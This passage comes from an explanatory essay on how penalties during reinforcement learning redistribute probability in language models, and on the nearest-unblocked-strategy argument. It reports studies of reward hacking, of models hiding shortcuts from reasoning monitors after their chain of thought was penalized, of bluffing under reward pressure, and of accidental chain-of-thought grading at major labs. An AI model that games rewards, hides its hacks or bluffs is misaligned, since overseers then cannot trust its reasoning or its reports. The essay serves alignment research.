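This success depended on which other outputs could gain probability. Before this training, the model already solved 96.9 percent of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, so it could produce a correct solution to nearly every problem. A second model, Qwen3-4B, could also already solve most of them. In its "thinking" mode, it writes long reasoning and solves 94.5 percent on the first attempt. Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode switched off. Penalizing wrong answers brought it to 94.0 percent, nearly matching its score in thinking mode, while training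 on right answers did not improve it. If the most likely alternative to a wrong answer had been another wrong answer, the same update would first have raised the probability of that second error, and training would have had to penalize it too.

### Penalties on outputs that are already unlikely

In the gerbil example, the penalty on drinking also lowered eating. This is a small case of what *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls the squeezing effect. Ren and Sutherland were studying direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Other researchers had noticed that both answers often became less likely, and Ren and Sutherland wanted to know which outputs became more likely instead.

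The first experiments used a simple classifier that chose among 50 classes, and each applied one penalty with a step size of 0.5. When all the classes were about equally likely, the lost probability spread evenly over the rest. A more realistic starting point gave classes 5 to 11 high probabilities and the others low ones. From there, a penalty on class 11, the most likely, moved probability to classes 6, 9 and 10 and left the others almost unchanged. A penalty on class 42, which had a probability of roughly one in 100,000, sharply raised the probability of class 11 and lowered that of every other class, including 6, 9 and 10.

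The experiments with language models used DPO on 5,000 examples at a time, with answers fixed in advance. Many rejected answers in such a dataset are ones the model would hardly ever write. Ren and Sutherland tracked the probabilities of the preferred answers, the rejected answers, rephrasings of both and several kinds of unrelated text. Almost all of these probabilities fell, and the lost probability moved to the most likely token at each position. The total log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, or passes through the data. This was faster than the preferred answers had risen during supervised fine-tuning, which directly trained the model to make them more likely.

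The tokens that gained probability were those the model already favored, and they need not form a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may be why models sometimes repeat the same phrases after DPO. As a remedy, they trained the model before DPO to produce the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones, so that the later penalty would fall on likely outputs. After four epochs of DPO, this model's responses were judged better than the ordinary model's in 69 percent of comparisons by ChatGPT and 60 percent by Claude. A developer may therefore do more harm by penalizing an answer that the model almost never gives than by penalizing a common one.

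Ren and Sutherland tested only fixed data. They expected fresh samples to reduce the problem, since a model mostly samples outputs it considers likely. Later papers question whether on-policy training avoids the problem altogether. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, and *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that penalties under a softmax favor the dominant path and give rarer valid options almost no boost. Huo, Wang and colleagues make the same argument in *SPS* (2026) for models whose probabilities are already concentrated. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and checked it every 100 steps. The share of competition problems it could solve within 128 attempts did not rise steadily, whether they trained on 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 questions.

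Squeezing could explain that flat curve, but so could a lack of new solutions for the model to find, or GRPO's rewards for right answers, which also concentrate probability. The remedy tested by Huo and colleagues gives somewhat better evidence. They alternated GRPO with a stage that trained the model to imitate some of its own attempts, favoring unlikely ones. On one benchmark, a smaller model's success rate within 128 attempts was 63.3 percent, 10 points higher than with GRPO alone. But imitating unlikely attempts could help for reasons other than undoing the effect of penalties.

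The gerbil example shows how these findings can be consistent with those of Zhu and colleagues, whose penalties preserved variety. The first penalty on shredding made the three probabilities more even, and two more made them much less even than at the start. A penalty's effect depends on how likely the penalized output is when the penalty arrives. On-policy training mostly penalizes likely outputs, but a long wrong answer will also contain a few tokens that were improbable when the model sampled them, and those get the penalty too. In Zhu and colleagues' formula, the penalized token's probability multiplies the whole update, which keeps penalties on improbable tokens weak. The usual update, based on the logarithm of the probability, has no such factor.

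### Outputs that share features

The calculation so far lets each logit move independently, but in a real network the logits depend on shared weights. The model represents the preceding text as a vector (a list of numbers), h, and each token i has a vector of the same size, W_i. The token's logit is the dot product of the two, which is large when they point in similar directions. Training can make a token less likely by moving h away from that token's vector, which also lowers the logits of tokens with similar vectors.

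A penalty can also make the outputs most similar to the penalized one less likely, instead of shifting probability to them. In Ren and Sutherland's DPO experiments, rephrasings of the rejected answers became unlikely faster than rephrasings of the preferred answers did, although the training data contained neither.

Shared features can also suppress the behavior that the trainer wants. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied "likelihood displacement", in which DPO makes the preferred answer less likely even as it widens the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. They trained small language models on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. When the preferred answer was "No" and the rejected one was "Never", OLMo-1B's largest drop in the probability of "No" was from 0.85 to 0.01. "Yes" was among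 the tokens that became more likely.

Their analysis explains how training against "Never" can produce "Yes". For one-token answers, training on a pair pushes h in the direction W₊ − W₋, the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list. Any token whose own list points that way gains probability. If "No" and "Never" share a component that represents disagreement, the subtraction largely cancels it, and what remains may have little to do with disagreeing. The more similar the two lists are, the more of the preferred token's list the subtraction cancels.

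The same thing happened in a more practical setting, when Razin and colleagues tried to train two models to refuse unsafe requests more reliably. For each request, they sampled two answers from the model, labeled the better one as preferred, and trained with DPO on the pairs. Since the models already refused most of the time, both answers were refusals for more than 70 percent of the requests, and the training penalized one refusal in favor of another. On the training requests, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. Refusal rates fell similarly on test requests.

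Razin and colleagues developed a score to find the pairs responsible. It measures how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers are. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. Training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop. Simpler measures, such as the number of edits between the two answers, did not predict which pairs would cause displacement, so a person comparing the texts might not spot the risky ones.

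Razin and colleagues sampled the answers in this experiment from the models themselves, but they did so only once and then kept the answers fixed. A milder version of the problem also occurs when the model generates new samples during training. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that under GRPO, penalizing wrong answers can leave the correct answers barely more likely than before, or even less likely. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools. It found that the problem is worse when the model gave the wrong response a low probability, as in the squeezing effect, or when the model's internal representations of the wrong and correct responses are similar, as in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

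A shortcut and an honest solution to the same programming task may well share most of their code. A penalty on the shortcut could then also lower the probability of the honest solution, and the output that becomes more likely might resemble neither.

### Staying close to the starting model

Developers often add a term to the training objective that discourages the model from moving far from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. The term uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

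KL(π‖π₀) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

Here π is the current policy and π₀ the reference. The divergence is zero when the two policies match, and it grows when π gives a lot of probability to outputs that were rare under π₀. If training maximizes the average score r(y) minus β times the divergence, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

With a score of −1 for shredding, 0 for the other activities and β = 1, the gerbil network's best policy gives shredding a probability of 0.356, eating 0.483 and drinking 0.161. Eating is still exactly three times as likely as drinking, so a KL term leads to proportional sharing in the end. It prevents the runaway growth of the most likely alternative that repeated penalties would otherwise cause. It also keeps some of the penalized behavior, and more of it as β increases.

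A KL term protects the intended behavior only if that behavior was already common. In the example with task scores, when β is 1, honest solutions are the most likely output at 46 percent, and unmentioned shortcuts are at 19 percent. When β is 0.1, unmentioned shortcuts rise to 97 percent. Zhu and colleagues note that developers training models to reason often make the KL coefficient very small or drop it altogether, because this improves performance. The highest-scoring escape gains the most probability under these settings.

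Even without a KL term, on-policy training seems to keep a model fairly close to where it started. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning. They trained a language model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. GRPO rewarded only success. They then tested each model on unrelated tasks to measure forgetting. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained with GRPO had forgotten much less.

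To see why, they designed a small problem with many equally good solutions. A network was shown a handwritten digit and could answer with any even digit if it was even, or any odd digit if it was odd. How far the network had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task, explained 96 percent of the variance in forgetting, whichever training method they used, compared with 71 percent in the language models. Among the policies that solved the new task, reinforcement learning tended to reach ones close to the starting policy.

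This closeness came from training the model on its own samples, not from the penalties. On the science questions, Shenfeld and colleagues tested four methods, which covered every combination of fresh answers from the model or fixed answers, with or without penalties for wrong ones. The two methods that used fresh answers had similar effects and moved the model less than the two that used fixed answers, which also had similar effects to each other.

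Shenfeld and colleagues define the "closest" successful policy as the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. If every output either succeeds or fails, this policy drops the failing outputs and rescales the rest. For the gerbil network with shredding ruled out, the probabilities would be 0, 0.75 and 0.25, which is proportional sharing again. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that an idealized version of policy-gradient training converges to the closest policy under certain conditions. The plain logit updates in the gerbil example drift away from it, since after three penalties eating was more than eight times as likely as drinking. On-policy training therefore tends to stay close to the starting policy, but this tendency doesn't determine exactly where the probability goes. The new outputs also may not resemble the old ones even when the KL divergence is small, because it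 compares the probabilities of outputs and not their meanings.

Work from 2026 gives stronger support to the claim that training on a model's own samples reduces forgetting than to the claim that a single distance explains why. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes a simple mathematical model with one old and one new behavior. Supervised training on the new behavior alone drives the old one's share to zero, while reinforcement learning with a KL term can target a mixture that retains both. But *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a case where the model trained by reinforcement learning had the larger KL divergence and still kept more of its earlier ability. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two training methods moved a model almost the same distance by a different measure, yet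 the model retained 83 percent of its earlier performance under one method and 95 percent under the other.

### Naming a destination

A penalty makes one output less likely, but the softmax and the shared weights determine what replaces it. In *Distillation as Probability Transport*, Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in a setting where the right replacement is known. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model supplies its own probabilities for each token. The usual method reduces these probabilities to one score for the token that the student sampled. When that score is negative, the update is the gradient penalty described above. By their measure, 68.3 percent of the resulting change went to tokens that should not have been involved.

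Their alternative pairs a token that the student uses too much with one that the teacher uses more. It raises the second token's logit relative to the first's, so that the direct effects on all other logits cancel out. The leakage fell to 13.8 percent. Xia and colleagues also varied only the destination, keeping the penalized tokens and the size of the change the same. This made a small difference to average accuracy on mathematics problems, which was 62.7 percent with random destinations, 63.7 percent with destinations matched for how common they were, and 64.4 percent with the teacher's. The method needs a teacher that already assigns more probability to the intended behavior, which a developer who has only a rule for detecting bad outputs lacks.

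## The nearest-unblocked-strategy argument and what "nearest" measures

A well-known argument in AI safety predicts how penalties will fail, starting from what a system is searching for rather than from what it already does, as the softmax calculation did. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set it out in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. He considers an AI that picks whichever option scores best on some criterion. Suppose the best option is X, but the programmers dislike X and subtract a penalty from the score of everything they take to be X. The AI then picks the best remaining option, which may be X′, an option very similar to X that the penalty doesn't cover.

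### Patching a goal

Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it thinks of giving people heroin. The programmers catch the plan in time and penalize it by 100 points, so the AI plans to give people cocaine. They penalize every prohibited drug, and it starts looking for a new drug. They broaden the penalty to cover forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug. The AI then plans to build a separate machine to do it, to pay humans to do it, and finally to advertise heroin.

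After one more penalty the AI goes back to taking out the garbage, and all seems well. Later it becomes too capable for the programmers to edit against its will, and it finds that it can alter people's brains to produce extreme amounts of natural opiates. Each patch worked on the options the AI could think of at the time, so its good behavior afterward was no evidence about the options it would think of later.

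A larger penalty on heroin would not have helped, because cocaine doesn't trigger it. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) offers some evidence from real training. The researchers multiplied the deductions in a scoring rubric by up to 20 in one set of experiments and added constraints during training in another. They concluded that the constraints narrowed or slowed the model's exploration without fundamentally changing its objective, and they saw a similar pattern with the deductions.

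Yudkowsky argues that the problem is foreseeable under three conditions:

1. The AI is searching for options that meet a fixed criterion, so whatever recommended X may also recommend its close relatives.
2. The space of options is too rich for anyone to list those relatives. In tic-tac-toe, a programmer who forbids the center square can check the other eight and confirm that none of them works as a center under another name. Nobody can do that for every chemical or scheme with much the same effect as heroin.
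3. The programmers cannot specify completely what they value. Chess is also too rich to list, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its programmers don't need an endless series of patches against bad moves.

The third condition is why the programmers can't simply penalize "anything of low value". Yudkowsky gives the example of "poisonous", which people can say in one word even though it covers an extremely complicated set of molecules. He would rather have an AI choose from a list of approved strategies than from every conceivable strategy except those on a forbidden list.

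His evidence that this happens in practice comes from people. When a law bans or penalizes a profitable practice, businesses often move to the closest practice that the wording still allows. A computer program, Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, did something similar in the early 1980s. It designed fleets for a naval war game whose rules required each fleet to keep some ships away from the battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders, so a damaged ship at the front could trade places with a fresh one from the rear. The organizers slowed these swaps from 1982 onward. One loophole that followed was a ship that sank itself when damaged, so that it would not make the fleet less agile. Sinking a damaged ship looks nothing like moving it to the rear, but both keep it from holding back the other ships.

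### Whether anyone would build such a system

One commenter on Arbital, apparently the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, agreed with most of this but doubted that it would matter. He thought people were unlikely to build a system that maximizes something subject to ad hoc penalties, because that design "looks totally doomed". Penalties are a rough stand-in for what people value, and he found no such stand-in promising. He read the problem as an argument against giving an AI an explicit goal. A researcher who dismisses the problem may only mean that sophisticated AI systems will not work that way.

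In his reply, Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano disagreed about how advanced AI will choose its actions. Yudkowsky expected it to search a rich space for the best option. He guessed that Christiano had in mind approval agents, which do what an overseer would approve of and have no separate goal. Yudkowsky bet that these would also turn out to be maximizing once someone worked out the design in more detail. That is plausible, because an overseer's approval is also a criterion, and an agent that searches hard for approval might find a close variant of something the overseer has learned to reject. He also promised to state clearly that the argument assumes maximizing, or something close to it, in a rich domain where nobody can fully specify the values.

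Researchers have since built a system much like the one Christiano thought nobody would build. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a language model to reply to patients as a counselor. Its main score came from a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which of two replies a psychologist would prefer. Every five training steps, a second language model read a sample of replies, looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favor, and could add one penalty to a list. The total score was

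r(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − 0.5 · n(x, y)

where r_RM is the reward model's score for reply y to conversation x, and n is the number of listed penalties that the reply triggers.

The patches improved quality, which Baldo and colleagues measured with a separate counseling benchmark scored from 1 to 6. When they trained on the reward model alone, quality peaked at 3.69 but fell to an average of 3.39 in the last quarter of the run, even though the reward model's score kept rising. With the penalties, quality peaked at 3.92 and averaged 3.84 in the last quarter.

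The list of penalties still reads a little like the happiness story. At step 25 the second model penalized padding a suggested activity with scientific explanation that the patient had not asked for. It added penalties at step 57 for explaining the clinical rationale of a tool, at step 102 for unprompted "mini-lectures", and at steps 162 and 177 for explaining techniques. Each penalty had passed a check meant to reject duplicates of those already in force. But the descriptions overlap so much that the second model may have been describing one persistent habit in different words, rather than a counselor moving from one variant to the next.

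The word "Okay" is a clearer case. Without penalties, the share of replies that opened with it grew from almost none to about 60 percent. With penalties, the share grew in the same way until one penalty explicitly covered "Okay". The earlier penalties had not taught the model to avoid stock phrases in general.

These results don't refute Yudkowsky's warning, because the second model kept adding penalties throughout the run. In his story, the harm comes after the programmers can no longer add any.

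### Learning the pattern behind the patches

An AI that understood why people had added a patch might not need further patches. In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) proposed that an AI should treat a penalty as information about what people value. It would interpret "avoid X" as "a person is telling me to avoid X" and infer what else that person would want it to avoid. He compared this to an image-recognition network learning what dogs look like in general from photographs of particular dogs.

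In Armstrong's example, a robot crosses a grid to reach a flag, loses one point for every turn it takes, and runs over a baby. If the programmers add a penalty of 100 points for running over babies, the robot goes around the baby and smashes some vases. Armstrong proposes that the robot treat the baby as one example of the things people care about. From other examples, it might estimate that people value one in six unfamiliar objects, each at a tenth of the baby's value. The expected penalty for running over an unfamiliar object is then 10/6, or about 1.7 points. The best route takes nine turns and crosses two such objects, for an expected score of −9 − 2 · (10/6), or about −12.3.

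The robot could also learn from the way people correct themselves. Suppose people value one in three objects, but they first estimate one in twelve, then one in nine, then one in six, and stop there. A robot that noticed every estimate was too low could go straight to one in three. It would then expect to lose an average of 3.3 points for each unfamiliar object it crushed. This makes longer detours worthwhile, and in Armstrong's example the robot now risks crushing only one object.

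In the comments, Wei Dai asked how the AI would discover an uncertainty that people had left out. If they told it that some harmful thing certainly had a value of zero, it was unclear what could make the AI doubt them. He also worried that an AI with a permanently vague goal would get in the way of people who later worked out what they wanted. Armstrong replied that the last part of his proposal was more aspirational than developed. His main point was that the problem can be beaten in some circumstances.

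Armstrong and Yudkowsky differ on how much a set of examples can convey. Yudkowsky expected labeled examples of unwanted behavior to miss many dimensions of what people value. Baldo and colleagues tested a simple version of the question. They collected about 15,000 pairs of replies from their training run, each pair responding to the same conversation. One reply in each pair had a high score and triggered no penalties, and the other triggered at least one. They then trained a new reward model on these pairs and the roughly 30,000 examples used to train the original.

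The counselor exploited the new reward model as well. Quality again rose and then declined while the score kept climbing. Most of the bad habits were different, although asking several questions at once appeared on both lists under the same name. So thousands of examples of past exploits did not teach this reward model the general pattern. Armstrong's proposal goes further, though, because his AI would also estimate how incomplete its examples were, which the reward model did not do.

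### Four distances

Yudkowsky describes X′ both as the next-best option and as the one most similar to X, but an option can be one without being the other. A maximizer compares options by score alone, so X′ will resemble X only where similar actions have similar effects, as they do with heroin and cocaine. Altering people's brains has an effect similar to giving them heroin, but the two actions have little else in common.

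"Nearest" can therefore refer to at least four distances. A behavior can be near in form if it looks like the penalized one, in prior probability if the learner already does it often, or in value if it scores almost as well under the unchanged goal. The fourth distance is between the whole model before and after training, measured by KL divergence or by how far the weights have moved.

A small example shows how the first three differ and how a KL term trades probability against value. Suppose a model can make people happy in four ways, with the invented starting probabilities and scores below, and the programmers forbid heroin completely. The last three columns show the best policy for three values of β, the strength of the KL term.

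| Option | Starting probability | Score | β = 4 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling jokes | 98% | 1 | 94% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| Giving heroin (forbidden) | 1% | 11 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Giving cocaine | 0.9% | 8 | 5% | 52% | 14% |
| Altering brains | 0.1% | 10 | 1% | 43% | 86% |

With a strong KL term, the model mostly tells jokes, as it did before. With a weak one, it mostly alters brains, the permitted option with the highest score. Cocaine, the option most like heroin, comes first only when β is between about 0.9 and 1.5. Its resemblance to heroin doesn't affect the result, because the calculation uses only probabilities and scores. Cocaine leads in that range because it scores far better than jokes and is nine times as common as altering brains.

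These figures apply the earlier rule for the best policy, π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β), to the permitted options. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain where the rule comes from. Call the policy it describes π*, and let Z be the total by which the rule divides to make the probabilities sum to one. The average score minus the KL penalty can then be rewritten as

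β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is highest when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same proof for agents that act over many steps.

Korbak and colleagues also describe the two extremes. Without a KL term, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, even if the score perfectly measures what people want. With a ban but no score, such as a rule that a chatbot must never curse, the best policy spreads the curses' probability over all other outputs in proportion to how likely each already was. A mild insult and a remark about the weather become more likely by the same factor, so a ban by itself does not favor the outputs nearest to a curse.

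### How much protection KL divergence gives

A penalty on KL divergence from the starting model is surprisingly small for strange, high-scoring outputs. Suppose the starting model produced some output one time in a million, and the trained model produces it one time in a hundred. If other probabilities change only to make room for it, the KL divergence is about 0.08. If the output had started out a thousand times rarer, the divergence would be about 0.15. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of the output's rarity, so a score that grows faster than that can outweigh the penalty for almost any departure from the starting model.

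Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors in a reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, for which the prospects are better. They warn that future rewards may have heavy-tailed errors, since heavy tails are common in the real world.

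Another difficulty is that the starting model may be only a prediction of how a trustworthy agent would behave. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL constraint to such a model does not reliably control an advanced agent. They considered the systems of the time too weak to fail in exactly this way, but found signs of the failure when they trained a language model with reinforcement learning.

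A limit on visible changes gives even less assurance. People sometimes improve a model by rewriting its prompt, with a cap on how much text they may change. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) contrasts this cap with a KL penalty, which constrains behavior directly. The cap limits only the text, so someone still has to test how the edited prompt affects the model's behavior.

### What training can reach

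An ideal maximizer would choose to alter brains even if it had never done anything similar. On-policy training can only reinforce outputs that the model samples, so it usually acts on outputs that are already likely. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, measured how strong this tendency is. They trained two models with automatic checkers, either on mathematics or on following explicit instructions, and looked at the points in a response where the next-token probabilities had changed most. At those points, between 89.3 and 99.4 percent of the trained model's top choices had already been among the starting model's top three, depending on the model, the training and the test.

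Training did sometimes shift the models to outputs that had been rare. After training on instructions, the two models began their answers to competition mathematics problems with tokens whose average probabilities had started at only 1.9 and 0.4 percent. Their responses shifted from step-by-step working toward answering immediately. A probability of 0.4 percent still means about one sample in 250, which is often enough to come up during training. Wei and colleagues ran each training setup only once, so the percentages could differ in another run.

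An option's value also matters in training, but it depends on how well the model can carry out the option. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models on logic problems that asked whether a conclusion followed from some facts and rules. A model always earned a small reward for saying, without proof, that the conclusion followed. It earned a larger reward for saying that the conclusion did not follow, but only if it also correctly listed everything that did. When the conclusion did not follow, the first answer was a bluff and the second was honest.

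Before this training, one model's lists were correct 66 percent of the time. In one set of runs, the reward for a correct honest answer was about 1.39 times the reward for a bluff. Honesty would have earned a perfect reasoner about 40 percent more than bluffing, but it earned this model about 8 percent less, since 0.66 × 1.39 ≈ 0.92. Training therefore pushed the model toward bluffing. In all three runs, after 160 steps, it gave the honest verdict on at most 47 percent of the problems where bluffing was possible.

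Bottman and Oblomkov then trained the same model with a larger reward for honest answers and later cut the reward to the lower level. This time the model stayed at least 67 percent honest in three runs. Because the final rewards were identical, an ideal maximizer would have ended up behaving the same way both times. The trained model behaved differently because it entered the last stage with more skill and a stronger habit of attempting honest answers.

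Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments on code isolate the effect of shared weights. Two models had to say whether a program was correct or buggy, and they earned a reward for finding a real bug. When this reward was very generous, the models called only 45 and 52 percent of correct programs correct, even though calling a correct program buggy could never earn the reward. The update from one program changes the verdict on another to the extent that their gradients overlap, meaning that the two programs would move the weights in similar directions. Closeness in weights can therefore spread a behavior to cases where it earns no reward. It can also make a close variant of a penalized output less likely along with the output itself, as happened to the rephrasings in Ren and Sutherland's experiments, which is the opposite of what the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument predicts.

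### The distance that animals and trained models share

The punished animals' shifts can be sorted by the same distances. The table compares three of these shifts with Google's training run and the end of Yudkowsky's story.

| Shift | Alike in form? | Already happening? | Earns the same reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeon: from pecking the key to pecking the wall | Yes | Yes, as misses | No |
| Gerbil: from eating to shredding paper | No | Yes, more than anything else | No |
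| Gerbil: from shredding paper to biting the floor | Partly | Only once the shocks began | No |
| Google's model: from discussed to unmentioned shortcuts | Yes | Yes, in 11.2 percent of its reward hacks | Yes |
| Yudkowsky's AI: from heroin to altering brains | No | No | Yes |

Pecking the wall doesn't meet the definition of a nearest unblocked strategy, though it looks like one, because the new behavior has to serve the same goal as the old one. The gerbils' switch from eating to shredding fits the definition even less, since shredding was near only in prior probability.

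Prior probability is the only measure of "nearest" that fits all the observed shifts, and it fits them only if behavior is counted from when the penalty takes effect. Floor biting does not fit if probability is measured from the baseline sessions, but the gerbils were already doing it often by the time it increased and replaced shredding. Prior probability also governs a network's training, through both the softmax and the sampling of outputs.

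Similarity of form predicts the replacement behavior less reliably. It fits the pigeons and Google's model, but both also moved to something they already did, and the gerbils shifted to behavior that did not resemble what was punished. Value also matters to animals and models, but only among options they have tried, whereas an ideal maximizer ranks every permitted option by value. A weaker KL term and wider sampling bring a trained model closer to that ideal, because rare, high-scoring outputs are then penalized less and are more likely to appear.

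## What models did when a penalty missed part of the unwanted behavior

In one training run, Google's developers wanted to discourage shortcuts, but the penalty accidentally also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The model shifted toward taking shortcuts without mentioning them, which it already did sometimes and which still earned the full score. In a passage of the safety report that Cheng quotes, Google uses the run to estimate how training affects a model's reasoning. Terms connected with hacking became 61 percent rarer, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

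This is obfuscated reward hacking, and it happened at a major developer without anyone intending it. The run was small, however, and did not contribute to any production model.

### What Google's percentages count

According to that passage, the 11.2 and 36.4 percent are shares of the model's reward hacks, not of all its attempts, so they don't show whether hacking as a whole became more or less common. Unmentioned hacks probably did increase in number, because the total number of hacks would have had to fall by more than 69 percent to offset their larger share.

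The 61 percent fall is in the number of hacking terms used, so it does not mean that the number of openly discussed hacks fell by 61 percent. A model that used a hacking term five times per hack at the start and twice at the end would still be mentioning every hack. The table shows what the two shares would imply for three totals, starting from 100 hacks and assuming the same number of attempts throughout.

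| Total hacks by the end | Mentioned (88.8 at the start) | Unmentioned (11.2 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| 126 (up 26 percent) | 80.1 | 45.9 |
| 100 (no change) | 63.6 | 36.4 |
| 54.5 (down 46 percent) | 34.6 | 19.8 |

Openly discussed hacks fall by 61 percent only in the last row, which requires total hacking to fall by nearly half. Google also reported that solution features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common, which points toward the first row. But those features are signs of hacking, and they can become more common without hacking increasing at the same rate. Total hacking probably rose, though these figures don't establish the exact total.

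If the first row is right, the model mentioned its hacks less and also hacked more often. Unmentioned hacks rose by about 35 while mentioned ones fell by only 9, so roughly three quarters of the increase came at the expense of attempts without hacks. The penalty on mentioning hacks cannot explain that part by itself. The model probably hacked more because hacks earned a higher score.

Google had a comparable run in which the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the first run. It is weaker evidence about the hacking itself, because training that rewards shortcuts can make them more common whether or not anything penalizes the reasoning. If hacks increased in the second run while mentions stayed level, the share of hacks that went unmentioned may have risen there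 too.

Google uses monitors to read a model's reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. According to its safety report, as quoted by the AI newsletter thezvi, Google avoids "training directly against our monitors" and avoids using their outputs as a training signal. It still uses what the monitors find to harden its systems. This differs from penalizing reasoning, because repairing a task so that a shortcut no longer scores removes the reward for taking it, whether or not the model mentions it.

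### Accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic, like Google, let its scoring reach a model's reasoning by mistake. In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had allowed reward code to see the chain of thought in about 8 percent of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved office work, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

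Reward code with access to a model's reasoning does not necessarily penalize anything in it. Anthropic was uncertain how much the error had changed the final model, but thought it could plausibly have affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

Anthropic had made similar mistakes with the chain of thought (CoT) before. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, lists a separate error late in the training of Opus 4.6 and an earlier case involving Opus 4. The Opus 4 case seems to have happened because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to avoid training against the CoT.

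Redwood argues that inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward code received would probably have caught the larger error. If 8 percent of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 misses all of them only about once in 4,000 tries. The earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01 percent of samples, so the same inspection would have had at most a 1 percent chance of finding it. For errors that small, Redwood suggests an automated test that changes only the reasoning in an episode and checks whether the score changes.

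OpenAI built an automated system to search for cases where training had accidentally graded a model's reasoning, and the system found some. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that this happened in parts of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and a series of "Instant" models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how well a monitor could detect misbehavior by reading the models' reasoning, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

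OpenAI's main evidence was that the graders, which were language models, gave much the same scores whether or not they could see the reasoning, and that a standard measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on that measure.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI, but describes a way that real damage could have escaped both checks. The affected grader handled 1.5 percent of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1 percent of those episodes, and the grader lowered the score only in those cases, the penalty would apply to about 15 episodes in every million. A comparison of average scores would not reveal so rare a penalty. In a very large training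 run, however, it may be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning that wish, and the general measure of monitorability would not change.

Redwood put the chance of this kind of outcome at around 3 percent. The reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence had removed about 80 percent of the extra worry the news would otherwise have caused.

OpenAI's result may differ from Google's because the two models were under different amounts of pressure. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, which its model was taking and discussing from the start. OpenAI's graders could see the reasoning but, as far as anyone could measure, made little use of it. A small penalty on a statement the model rarely makes also provides little signal for on-policy training.

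### When only the output is scored

Leaving a model's reasoning unscored does not fully protect that reasoning. Drori and colleagues reported in 2025 that penalties applied only to outputs can change it too. In its review, Redwood calls this effect spillover and suspects it may have affected the monitorability of OpenAI's models more than the small amount of accidental grading of their reasoning did.

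Part of the reason is the way training assigns credit. A model given a prompt q writes reasoning c and then an output o, and the log-probability of the whole response splits into two terms:

log π(c, o | q) = log π(c | q) + log π(o | c, q)

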